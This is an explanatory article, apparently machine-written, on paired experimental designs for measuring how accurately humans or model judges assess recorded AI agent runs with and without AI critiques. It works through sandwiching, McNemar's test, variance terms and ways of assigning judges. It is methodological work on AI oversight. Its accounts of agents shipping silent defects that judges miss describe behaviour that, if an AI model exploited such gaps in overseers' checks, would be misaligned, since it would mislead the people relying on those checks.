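# Paired within-episode designs for comparing AI oversight conditions

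## What does it mean to judge the same episode under each oversight condition?

A paired within-episode design compares methods for checking an AI agent's work. Researchers record a set of agent runs once, then have people or models judge those same recordings under every method. This way, no method can look better just because it was tested on easier runs. The design resembles within-subjects experiments in psychology and crossover trials in medicine, in which each participant receives every treatment being compared.

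### Episodes and their judges

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task over many steps with little human direction. An episode is the record of one agent's run on one task, including its steps and final output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of things after the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with a message confirming the booking, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

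Because of that gap, somebody has to check the agent's work. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 episodes in which the model GPT-5.4 tried to resolve reported issues in open-source Python projects. Of the resulting patches, 101 failed hidden tests, and 76 of those left out something the issue required. One issue required a database lookup in the web framework Django to reject any value other than true or false. The agent edited the right code, added a guard and wrote a test for it, but the guard still let the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to "true".

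Benchmark tasks have hidden tests, but new work that a user gives an agent does not, so a person or another model must judge the result. People are not very good at this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, a silent defect or a visible failure. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people worked with a web-browsing agent on errands such as comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. Ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer.

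Models also serve as judges, because human time is scarce. They are often weaker than the agent they check, because safety researchers want to know whether a less capable overseer can supervise a more capable system, a question that becomes more pressing as agents improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

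### Conditions, and a running example

An oversight condition is the set of materials, help and instructions a judge has when assessing an episode. Suppose a research team has 100 recorded coding-agent episodes and knows whether the agent succeeded in each. Under condition A, the judge reads the episode unaided and gives a verdict of success or failure. Under condition B, the judge reads the same material plus an AI critique, a language model's written account of errors in the agent's work. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known outcomes. The team wants to know how much judge accuracy changes between A and B.

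Seeing a critique can make a judge's verdict better or worse, because critiques contain mistakes too. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had experienced data scientists check model-written critiques of recorded agent runs. The data scientists agreed with the best critic model about where an error lay roughly 88 percent of the time, and with its reasoning about 65 percent of the time. A judge under condition B may therefore find a bug they would otherwise have missed, or reject sound work because of a bad objection. Guo and colleagues saw both effects when they gave model reviewers organised but unchecked notes on what a patch might be missing. GPT-4.1, given such notes on a small set of 32 episodes, caught 91 percent of the defective patches but also rejected 86 percent of the acceptable ones.

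Judge accuracy can hide a trade between catching more defects and rejecting more good work. A judge who rejected all 154 of the GPT-5.4 patches without reading them would be right on 101 of them, an accuracy of 66 percent. It therefore helps to report the share of defects caught and the share of good work rejected alongside accuracy.

A condition can also change several things at once. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model judged the same set of more than 400 recorded episodes under four conditions. These crossed what the judge saw (the agent's final reply alone, or every step) with what the prompt asked for (a verdict on the reply, or a check of each step). For faults that left the final reply unchanged, the judge needed to see the steps. What the prompt asked for mattered for only two types of fault. In the running example, if the instructions under B also told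 judges to hunt for bugs, the team could not tell whether a gain came from the critique or the instructions, even with paired episodes.

### Where the trusted label comes from

Measuring judge accuracy requires an answer that the experimenter has and the judge lacks. The usual method is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The model is more capable than non-experts, who cannot do the task reliably alone, but less capable than experts, who can. The non-experts work with the model without help from the experts, who only grade the final result. Bowman and colleagues replaced the live experts with existing answer keys. Their participants averaged 57 percent on difficult exam questions alone and 75 percent with a chat assistant. On reading-comprehension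 questions about a long story, with five minutes per question, they averaged 49 percent alone and 77 percent with the assistant. The model's best results alone were about 66 percent on the exam questions and 67 percent on the reading questions, so people working with the model did better than either did alone. The participant averages come from four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group.

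Later studies kept the same basic question but varied the help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the progression from sandwiching to richer methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns human judges who know that the AI is usually but not always right.

For agent episodes, the trusted label can come from hidden tests, as in the GPT-5.4 collection. Experimenters also know which outputs are defective when they arrange the defects themselves, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. Where neither is possible, people have to label the episodes. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents operating computers, three annotators independently labeled each episode, and disagreements went through a further review. The whole effort took roughly 800 hours.

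Any of these sources can be wrong. Anthropic reports that an evaluation marked its model Claude Opus 4.5 as failing a flight-booking problem because the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. A judge who approved that episode would be scored as wrong under both A and B.

### Three layouts

The team could spread its episodes over the two conditions in several ways.

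| Layout | Condition A (unaided) | Condition B (AI critique) | Difference in the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different episodes | 50 of the 100 episodes | The other 50 | Tasks and runs |
| Same task, fresh runs (same-task pairing) | One run on each of 100 tasks | A new run on each of those tasks | Runs |
| Same recorded episode (same-episode pairing) | All 100 episodes | The same 100 episodes | None, apart from the critique |

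If the team gives each condition different episodes, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but in any one experiment one group may happen to contain more of the quiet omissions that judges miss. Pairing runs of the same task removes the differences between tasks but leaves the agent's own variability, which can be large. Anthropic points out that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, two independent runs will end differently half the time. Even two failures can differ. One run might crash visibly while the other produces something like the Django patch, and any difference in how the judges performed would then partly reflect the difference between the bugs.

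Same-episode pairing removes this too. Whatever makes episode 37 hard to judge is there under both conditions.

### Sharing the episode and sharing the judge

In a paired design, an episode's two verdicts can come from the same judge or from different judges. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, classify psychology experiments in which participants respond to targets such as faces or words. They classify them by whether each participant appears in both conditions and, separately, whether each target does. The same classification fits oversight experiments, with judges as the participants and episodes as the targets.

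Bowman and colleagues had the same people work with and without the assistant, but on a separate sample of 100 questions each time. A team could instead keep the episodes the same and change the judges, with one group reading all 100 episodes unaided and another reading the same 100 with critiques. Guo and colleagues had the same reviewer models judge the same episodes under each kind of evidence. A human judge in such a design would read each episode twice, first under one condition and then under the other. This is same-judge pairing, which is stricter than same-episode pairing because it keeps the judge the same as well as the episode.

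Judd and colleagues also describe a counterbalanced design that is easy to mistake for same-judge pairing. Half the judges assess episodes 1 to 50 unaided and 51 to 100 with a critique, while the other half do the opposite. Every judge works under both conditions and every episode is judged under both, but no judge reads the same episode twice. In a paper, "within-subjects" may refer to this design, to same-judge pairing, or to the arrangement with separate questions that Bowman's team used.

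The distinction matters because judging a recorded episode under one condition doesn't change the episode for the next, but a human judge who has already read it may remember the bug. Greenwald (1976) grouped the ways one condition can affect a person's responses in another into practice, sensitization and carry-over, and all three can affect someone reading agent transcripts.

*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the simplest crossover trial in medicine. Researchers randomly assign each patient to receive treatment A and then B, or B and then A, so each patient serves as their own control. This removes the patient's general health from the comparison, much as judging the same episode under each oversight condition removes the episode's difficulty. But the first drug may still be affecting the patient when the second one starts,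 and the illness may change in the meantime. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* therefore recommends crossover trials only for conditions likely to stay stable and for treatments whose effects fade soon after they stop. Most such trials also include a washout, a gap that lets the first treatment wear off.

Oversight researchers can give the same recorded episode to a different judge under each condition, whereas clinical researchers cannot give one patient's exact illness to another. This keeps the benefit of a shared episode and avoids the problems of using the same human judge for each condition, but differences between judges can affect the comparison.

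A researcher can start every judgment with an empty context so that a model judge has no memory of its earlier verdict, but the model's behaviour may still shift over time. *trajectory-judge* describes an experiment in which an October rerun of an August judging prompt reproduced the earlier decision on only 289 of 400 episodes, although the judge's input had not changed. The experiment's comparison of four conditions avoided this problem because all four ran in a single session. Running condition A in August and condition B in October would not have avoided it, even with identical episodes.

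### Expert time

Same-episode pairing is most appealing when each verdict takes a lot of time, as it often does for agent episodes. Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of about two hours for a person to annotate one agent run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, although an experienced engineer would need only about one hour to do the task. In their own project, annotators only had to check errors that a model had already flagged, and each run still took 20 to 30 minutes. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark built on long recordings of computer use, reports 1.7 hours per recording for the first round of review alone, over 850 recordings. Shorter records take less time each, but the total can still be large. *MAADBench* (2026) cites an earlier project that spent 84.3 person-hours labelling 184 of them.

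At those rates, few teams can collect enough verdicts for chance differences in episode difficulty to average out. Pairing verdicts on the same episode removes those differences from the comparison, so the team can detect a smaller effect of the critique with the same expert hours. Pairing also requires fewer trusted labels. In the running example, the team needs 100 labels, each used to score verdicts under both conditions. With fresh runs on the same 100 tasks, it would need 200. The extra labels hardly matter when a test suite produces them in minutes, but they double the labeling cost when three annotators have to read every run.

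## How much precision does pairing buy?

Pairing removes episode difficulty from the comparison between oversight conditions, so its value depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from difficulty. If some episodes are easy and others hard whatever help the judge has, pairing can cut the number of verdicts a team needs by more than half. But pairing does little more than reduce the number of episodes needed if a judge's two verdicts on one episode differ almost as often as verdicts on two unrelated episodes.

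### Four parts of a score

Suppose a judge scores each episode, and a team compares the average score under condition A with the average under condition B. Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = condition effect + episode difficulty + episode-by-condition interaction + noise

A condition's effect is the average score under that condition, and the team wants to estimate the difference between the two effects. Episode difficulty is how far an episode scores above or below average under both conditions alike. An agent run that ends in a visible crash scores above average under both, because nearly every judge gets it right with or without a critique.

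The interaction is specific to one episode under one condition. A critique that identifies the bug in the Django patch helps more on that episode than critiques help on average, and a critique that raises a false objection helps less. Noise is whatever would change if the same judge assessed the same episode under the same condition again, with no memory of the first time. In a person, it may come from a lapse of attention, and in a language model, it comes mostly from random sampling of the output.

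The variance of each part, written σ², is its average squared distance from its mean. So σ²_episode measures how much episodes differ in difficulty, σ²_interaction how unevenly a condition works across episodes, and σ²_noise how much repeated judgments scatter. Let n be the number of episodes under each condition, with one judgment per episode. If the two conditions get different episodes, the variance of the estimated difference between them is

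unpaired variance = 2(σ²_episode + σ²_interaction + σ²_noise) / n

The 2 is there because two averages each bring their own uncertainty. If both conditions use the same episodes, the difficulty of episode 37 adds the same amount to both of its scores and drops out when the team subtracts one from the other:

paired variance = 2(σ²_interaction + σ²_noise) / n

Dividing the second by the first gives 1 − ρ, where ρ is σ²_episode divided by the sum of all three variances. ρ is the share of the variance in scores due to episode difficulty. It is also the correlation between an episode's scores under A and B, so a team can estimate it from a small pilot.

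For example, scores on a 100-point scale might have variances of 300 for difficulty, 50 for interaction and 150 for noise. With 100 episodes per condition, the unpaired variance is 2 × 500/100 = 10 and the paired variance is 2 × 200/100 = 4. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance and the typical size of the chance error, falls from 3.2 points to 2.0. If the judge's noise variance tripled to 450, pairing would reduce the standard error only from 4.0 points to 3.2.

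The derivation assumes that the parts are unrelated and that the first judgment does not affect the second. It also leaves out differences between judges, which add another term when different people give the two verdicts.

### One hundred episodes with right or wrong verdicts

In the running example, each verdict is either right or wrong. Suppose judges are right on 70 percent of episodes unaided and 80 percent with an AI critique.

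If the team uses different episodes for each condition, it needs 200 episodes. The variance of a right-or-wrong score with accuracy p is p(1 − p), so the standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100), or 6.1 percentage points. The observed gap of 10 points is 1.6 standard errors. If the critique made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten (p-value ≈ 0.10). By the usual threshold of 0.05, the team has not shown that the critique helps.

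With pairing, the team needs only 100 episodes, and each falls into one of four groups. The judge is right under both conditions, wrong under both, right only under A, or right only under B. Episodes in the last two groups are discordant. Two quite different sets of results both produce accuracies of 70 and 80 percent:

| | Right under both | Right only under A | Right only under B | Wrong under both | Standard error | Exact p |
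|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few discordant episodes | 68 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 3.6 points | 0.013 |
| Many discordant episodes | 62 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 5.0 points | 0.076 |

The standard error is the square root of the paired variance, (q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²)/n, where q_A is the share of episodes right only under A and q_B is the share right only under B. The variance is (0.14 − 0.01)/100 in the first row and (0.26 − 0.01)/100 in the second. The difference q_B − q_A is 10 points in both rows, so the standard errors differ only because the second row has more discordant episodes.

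The two accuracies do not determine the number of discordant episodes. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers on clean and altered versions of the same pictures, and give the limits on how many items can be right in both versions. By those limits, with accuracies of 70 and 80 percent, between 50 and 70 of 100 episodes can be right under both conditions. If 70 are right under both, every discordant episode favours the critique and the standard error is 3.0 points. At 56, the number expected if the two verdicts on an episode were unrelated, it is 6.1 points, the same as without pairing. At 50 it is 7.0 points, which is worse than without pairing. For pairing to reduce precision in this way, the critique would have to help mostly on episodes that unaided judges find hard and hurt on the ones they find easy.

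A reader can't work out how precise the comparison was from the two accuracies alone, such as 70 and 80 percent. Error bars on each accuracy don't help, because pairing doesn't shrink them. With 100 episodes, they are 4.6 points for A and 4.0 for B, however closely the verdicts agree. The counts of discordant episodes in each direction are enough to calculate the precision.

### McNemar's test

The p-values in the table come from the exact version of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results. The test uses only the discordant episodes, which the judge gets right under one condition and wrong under the other. Episodes with the same result under both conditions don't show which condition is better.

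If the critique made no difference, a discordant episode would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. The first row of the table has 14 discordant episodes, and only 2 favour A. The chance of 2 or fewer heads in 14 tosses is 106/16,384, or about 0.0065. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives 0.013.

In the second row, 8 of 26 favour A. Both rows have a surplus of 10 episodes favouring the critique, but a surplus of 10 is much less surprising in 26 tosses than in 14. The chance of 8 or fewer heads in 26 tosses is about 0.038, which doubles to 0.076. The calculation doesn't use the other 86 episodes in the first row or the other 74 in the second.

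The second result is close enough to 0.05 that the version of the test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions over 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rates. A test at the 5 percent level should give a false positive at most 5 percent of the time when there is no real difference. The exact test's false positive rate was so far below this limit that the test missed real differences. Even with 100 pairs, the rate was barely above 3 percent. The ordinary large-sample version, which divides the surplus by the square root of the number of discordant pairs, had a false positive rate above 5 percent in 29 percent of the combinations, but the rate never exceeded 5.4 percent.

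Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5 percent in their calculations, and it had nearly as much power as the large-sample version. For 8 against 18, the mid-p value is 0.052 and the large-sample p-value is just under 0.050. A team that chose its test after seeing the data could therefore report this result as significant or not. For 2 against 12, all three versions give a p-value below 0.02.

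### Fewer episodes and fewer judgments

Pairing can save a team resources in two ways, but only the first is certain. It always halves the number of episodes, and therefore trusted labels, needed for a given number of verdicts, even if the two verdicts on an episode are completely unrelated.

The team may also need fewer verdicts to reach the same precision, depending on ρ. To match the standard error of 3.6 points in the first row of the table, an unpaired experiment would need about 285 episodes per condition, or 570 verdicts in all, compared with 200 with pairing. To match the 5.0 points in the second row, it would need 148 per condition, or 296 verdicts. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 30 minutes per run. At that rate, the 370 verdicts saved in the first case would take between 120 and 185 hours, and the 96 saved in the second would take 32 to 48.

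The same variances help in planning a study. Suppose the team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points at the 0.05 level. The team would need roughly 100 episodes if results looked like the first row, and roughly 200 if they looked like the second. Without pairing, it would need about 290 for each condition, or 580 in total. A pilot that counts discordant episodes is therefore more useful for planning than one that only measures accuracy.

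When episodes and labels are cheap, the reason to pair is that it reduces the number of verdicts needed. Pairing also helps a team with expensive labelling and a cheap model judge, even when ρ is close to zero.

### What comparisons of language models show

Researchers who compare language models face the same choice, since they can give two models the same questions or different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, appears to have been the first to make the full case for pairing in evaluations of modern language models, though statisticians had long used paired tests and researchers in natural language processing had already written about statistical power.

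Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. When comparing oversight conditions, episodes take the place of questions and the two conditions take the place of the two models. Each score is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that varies each time the model answers. Pairing lowers the variance of the difference in mean scores by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where n is the number of questions and x_A and x_B are the question-dependent parts of the two models' scores. The covariance is large if the models tend to do well on the same questions. Miller calls this reduction "free" because anyone who has run both models on the same questions already has the data.

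Miller illustrates the gain with two models whose noiseless scores have a correlation of 0.5, and reports that pairing reduces the variance by one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This looks like an arithmetic slip, because the formula gives a reduction of one half, from 1/6 to 1/12, which agrees with 1 − ρ. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, derives the paired formula from a statistical model with a fixed effect for each language model and a random effect for each question, much like the four-part sum above. When there are two language models to compare, this reproduces Miller's estimator.

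Miller also recommends asking each model each question several times and averaging the scores. With K answers per question, the variance from noise in the answers falls to 1/K, while the variance from the choice of questions stays the same. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and noisy answers, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference that a paired comparison can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance.

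Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the size of these two parts across more than 100,000 pairs of models. The first, which Wang calls data noise, arises because a different sample of questions would give a different result. The second, prediction noise, arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. In a paired comparison, data noise corresponds to the interaction term, because the difficulty that both models share cancels out.

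For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate figures for two models that are right about half the time:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing and averaging each improve precision by the same modest amount when used alone, but by much more when used together. Pairing removes only the variation from shared difficulty, and averaging removes only the prediction noise. Using both leaves the variation that arises because one model is better on some questions and worse on others, which is small for similar models.

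Wang found that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, data noise contributed about a sixth as much as prediction noise. With one answer per question, a paired comparison of those versions on 500 software issues gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. An unpaired analysis of the same results could not reliably show which version was better.

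Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, for single answers, the paired variance of the difference between two models is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. For two models of similar accuracy, the unpaired variance would be twice that, so pairing halves the variance and ρ is about 0.5. If the rule held for the oversight example, with an average accuracy of 75 percent, about 20 of the 100 episodes would be discordant. Splitting them 5 to 15 gives an exact p-value of 0.04, which is between the two rows of the earlier table.

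It is uncertain whether the rule holds for oversight. Wang's data come from models answering questions, and Wang attributes the rule partly to how similar those models are. A judge's verdicts with and without a critique may be more alike than the answers of two separate models, which would increase the gain from pairing. But they may be less alike if the judge mostly repeats the critique.

The gain from pairing can vary widely, as human ratings of machine translation show. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculated how much the variance would have increased if people had rated the two translation systems in each pair on different texts instead of the same ones. Across six datasets, the average increase ranged from 16 percent to 181 percent, which means that pairing removed about 14 percent of the variance in the worst dataset and about 64 percent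 in the best. Pairing helped for nearly every pair of systems, but a team that planned its sample size around the best dataset would have had far too little data in the worst.

In the three datasets with the largest gains, annotators marked individual errors, while the two with the smallest gains used overall quality scores. Noise in the overall scores could explain this difference, but the datasets also differed in language and year, so the rating method may not be the reason.

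### Noisy judgments

Noise is the most likely reason for pairing to add less precision than expected, because pairing doesn't remove it. Model judges can give inconsistent verdicts on the same task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the model's own majority for that task. The verdict never changed on about three tasks in ten, but on 28 percent of the tasks more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

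Rates like these would produce many discordant episodes by themselves. If a judge departed from its usual verdict 13.6 percent of the time on every episode, two independent verdicts under identical conditions would differ on 23 or 24 episodes out of 100. That is nearly as many as in the second row of the earlier table, even though no critique is involved. The number would be somewhat lower if the judge's inconsistency were concentrated on a few hard episodes, as it was for Yagubyan's judge.

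Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and shuffled their order, which makes reversals more likely. Both judges are also old and small by current standards. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a similar problem with other models. Qwen 3, its most consistent judge on open-ended conversations, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

Judges of agent episodes can be more consistent when the question is concrete. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), model judges repeatedly scored recorded agent runs on several criteria. Agreement between repetitions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.70 for nearly all criteria. It reached 0.93 for the agent's efficiency and was lower for the quality of its plan. A team whose verdicts are too noisy may therefore gain more from a narrower question than from more episodes.

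Otherwise, the remedy is to repeat the judgment and average. If the judge assesses each episode K times under each condition, the paired variance becomes

2(σ²_interaction + σ²_noise/K) / n

This works with a model judge but not with a person, because people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang notes. Researchers can average over several people instead, but that introduces differences between those people.

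Repeats are no substitute for episodes, though. For a fixed number of verdicts, judging 200 episodes once is always at least as precise as judging 100 episodes twice, because new episodes reduce both terms in the formula and repeats reduce only the second. Repeats make sense when episodes cost more than verdicts. If running and labelling an episode costs c_E and a verdict costs c_J, the most economical number of repeats is

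K = √( (c_E / 2c_J) × (σ²_noise / σ²_interaction) )

If an episode costs as much as eight verdicts, and noise and interaction have equal variance, the team should collect two verdicts per condition on each episode. If the noise variance is instead four times the interaction variance, it should collect four. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that collecting more ratings per item can be an efficient way to reach statistical significance in human ratings of safety and toxicity, where people often disagree.

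Lowering the model judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to reduce noise changes what the experiment measures. Miller advises against this because it can turn noise into fixed errors. For example, a judge that is right 60 percent of the time on one episode and 40 percent on another becomes always right on the first and always wrong on the second, and repetition will not average that away. In Yagubyan's experiment, reversals occurred even at the lowest temperature.

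The other option is to take the majority verdict on each episode instead of the average accuracy. Wang gives the example of two models that are right 60 and 90 percent of the time on every question. With enough repetitions, each model's majority answer is always right, so the 30-point difference disappears. In an oversight experiment, asking the unaided judge many times would then work as well as giving it a critique. This comparison is useful if the judge's repeated verdicts will be decided by majority in actual use, but average accuracy is the relevant figure if it will give only one verdict per episode.

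A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes model judges that almost always repeated their own verdicts but strongly favoured whichever answer came first. A judge that approves every patch has no noise, so averaging its verdicts would give a very precise estimate of its accuracy, but that accuracy would depend only on the share of patches that are good.

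### Conditions that help on some episodes and hurt on others

Repeating judgments on the same episodes does not reduce the error from the interaction between episode and condition. If a critique helps on some episodes and misleads judges on others, the average effect depends on which episodes are in the sample, and only more episodes can reduce that uncertainty. The interaction is not a source of error, however, for a team that cares only about the episodes it has, for instance because they are the complete record of one deployment.

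With one verdict per condition, interaction can't be told apart from noise. Of the 8 episodes that judges got right only without the critique, some may have had a misleading critique, and on others the judge may just have been inconsistent. Repeating the judgments can separate the two. If a model judge gets an episode right nine times in ten unaided and twice in ten with the critique, the critique is almost certainly misleading. If it gets the episode right five times in ten either way, the episode is hard to judge.

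Some interaction is predictable, and a team can plan for it. Critiques tend to make judges more suspicious, which helps when the agent's work is defective and hurts when it is sound, as Guo and colleagues saw with unchecked notes. Suppose that 50 of the 100 episodes are defective and 50 are sound, and that the 26 discordant episodes in the second row of the table divide like this:

| | Right unaided | Right with critique | Right only unaided | Right only with critique | Exact p |
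|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 defective episodes | 30 | 43 | 2 | 15 | 0.002 |
| 50 sound episodes | 40 | 37 | 6 | 3 | 0.51 |
| All 100 episodes | 70 | 80 | 8 | 18 | 0.076 |

The overall result is inconclusive, but the critique clearly helped judges catch defects. Its effect on sound work is uncertain, since nine discordant episodes are too few to distinguish a small harm from no harm. A team that had decided in advance to analyse the two groups separately would have learned this from the same 200 verdicts, and would know to label more sound episodes next.

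## Should one judge see the episode twice, or should two judges see it once each?

The formulas for the gain from pairing left out differences between judges, which can add more error than pairing removes. If the six people who read episodes with an AI critique happen to be better reviewers than the six who read them unaided, the critique will look more useful than it is, even though both groups judged the same 100 episodes.

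A team can avoid this by having each judge assess an episode twice, once under each condition. It can also have two judges assess each episode once each, under different conditions, with every judge working under both conditions across different episodes. Or it can accept the problem and give each condition its own judges. In the first two designs, however, working under one condition may affect how a judge assesses episodes under the other.

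### Three ways to assign judges

In the grids below, each row is a judge, A means unaided, and B means with an AI critique. The first grid shows same-judge pairing, where AB means the judge saw the episode unaided first, and BA means the judge saw it with the critique first.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | AB | AB | BA | BA |
| Judge 2 | AB | AB | BA | BA |
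| Judge 3 | BA | BA | AB | AB |
| Judge 4 | BA | BA | AB | AB |

Radiologists often compare imaging methods this way. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes studies in which the same radiologists interpret the same patients' images under each test, often at least a month apart so they are less likely to remember the cases.

Different judges can see different episodes. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists read prostate scans with and without AI software, four weeks apart. Each radiologist had their own 30 cases, and read 15 with the software first and 15 without it first. The experiment therefore covered 480 cases instead of 30, for the same amount of reading. Judd and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of responses per person, giving everyone different items always gives more statistical power than giving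 everyone the same ones. However, using different episodes for each judge requires more trusted labels.

In a swap, the counterbalanced design that Judd and colleagues describe, judges exchange conditions halfway through and nobody sees an episode twice.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | A | B | B |
| Judge 2 | A | A | B | B |
| Judge 3 | B | B | A | A |
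| Judge 4 | B | B | A | A |

With separate groups, each judge works under only one condition, but both groups see the same episodes.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | A | A | A |
| Judge 2 | A | A | A | A |
| Judge 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Judge 4 | B | B | B | B |

All three grids pair the episodes, so episode difficulty cancels in each of them. They differ in what happens to the judges.

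### Which differences between judges cancel

A judge affects a score through their general skill, their fit with the episode, and their response to the condition. General skill is how often a judge is right overall, compared with other judges. Fit is how much better or worse a judge does on an episode than their skill and the episode's difficulty would suggest. For example, someone who has worked on Django for years may spot a Django bug that a generally better reviewer misses. Response is how much better or worse a judge does under a condition than their general skill would suggest. Some judges, for instance, make good use of critiques, while others ignore them.

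| Source of variance | Same-judge pairing | Swap | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode difficulty | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Judge's general skill | Cancels | Cancels | Remains |
| Fit between judge and episode | Cancels | Remains | Remains |
| Judge's response to the condition | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Episode-by-condition interaction | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Noise | Remains | Remains | Remains |

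Differences in general skill cancel when judges swap conditions, because each judge sees the same number of episodes in both. Suppose the first of two judges is 10 points more accurate than the second. On episodes 1 to 50, the first judge works unaided (condition A), which makes A look 10 points better than it should. On episodes 51 to 100, the first judge has the critiques (condition B), which makes B look 10 points better than it should. The two errors cancel in the average over all 100 episodes.

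Swapping judges between conditions does not cancel out how well a judge's expertise fits a particular episode. If a Django expert reads the Django episode unaided (condition A) and someone else reads it with the critique, the expert's advantage counts only towards condition A. To remove that advantage from the comparison, the same expert must also judge the episode with the critique.

Judd and colleagues give the standard error for each design. In the terms used here, with J judges in total, n episodes and V verdicts under each condition, the variance of the difference between the two conditions is

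same-judge pairing: 2σ²_response/J + 2σ²_interaction/n + 2σ²_noise/V

swap: 2σ²_response/J + 2σ²_interaction/n + 2(σ²_fit + σ²_noise)/V

separate groups: 4(σ²_skill + σ²_response)/J + 2σ²_interaction/n + 2(σ²_fit + σ²_noise)/V

The 4 in the last formula is there because each group has only half the judges.

Suppose the team has 12 judges and 100 episodes, and each judge has time for 100 verdicts. In same-judge pairing, each judge assesses 50 episodes twice. In the other two designs, each judge assesses all 100 once. Accuracy is in percentage points, and the variances are 48 for skill, 16 for response, 200 for fit, 500 for episode difficulty, 100 for the episode-by-condition interaction and 1,000 for noise. These figures are invented, but they add up to about the variance of a right-or-wrong verdict from judges who are right 75 percent of the time.

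| | Variance from judges' skill and response | Variance from interaction | Variance from fit and noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-judge pairing | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 points |
| Swap | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 points |
| Separate groups | 21.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 points |

Same-judge pairing is the most precise design, but only by a small margin. Having each judge work under both conditions, even on different episodes, gives nearly all the benefit of reusing judges.

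Fit could be larger than this. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. The raters' tastes for particular faces accounted for 33 percent of the variance, compared with 26 percent for differences between the faces and 15 percent for differences between the raters. Judging whether a patch works depends less on taste, but experience with a particular codebase could have a similar effect. If fit in the example were 600, about a third of the variance, and noise fell to 600 to keep the total the same, the standard error would be 2.6 points for same-judge pairing and would stay at 2.9 for a swap.

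### The floor under separate groups

With separate groups, most of the uncertainty in the example comes from differences between judges, which adding episodes doesn't reduce. Skill and response together have a variance of 64, so judges' underlying accuracy under either condition has a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of 6 judges has a variance of 64/6, and the difference between two such averages has twice that variance, 21.3, or a standard error of 4.6 points. Giving every judge 1,000 episodes instead of 100 would reduce the total standard error only from 5.2 points to 4.7. Even with unlimited episodes, the critique would have to improve accuracy by at least 9 points to produce a significant result.

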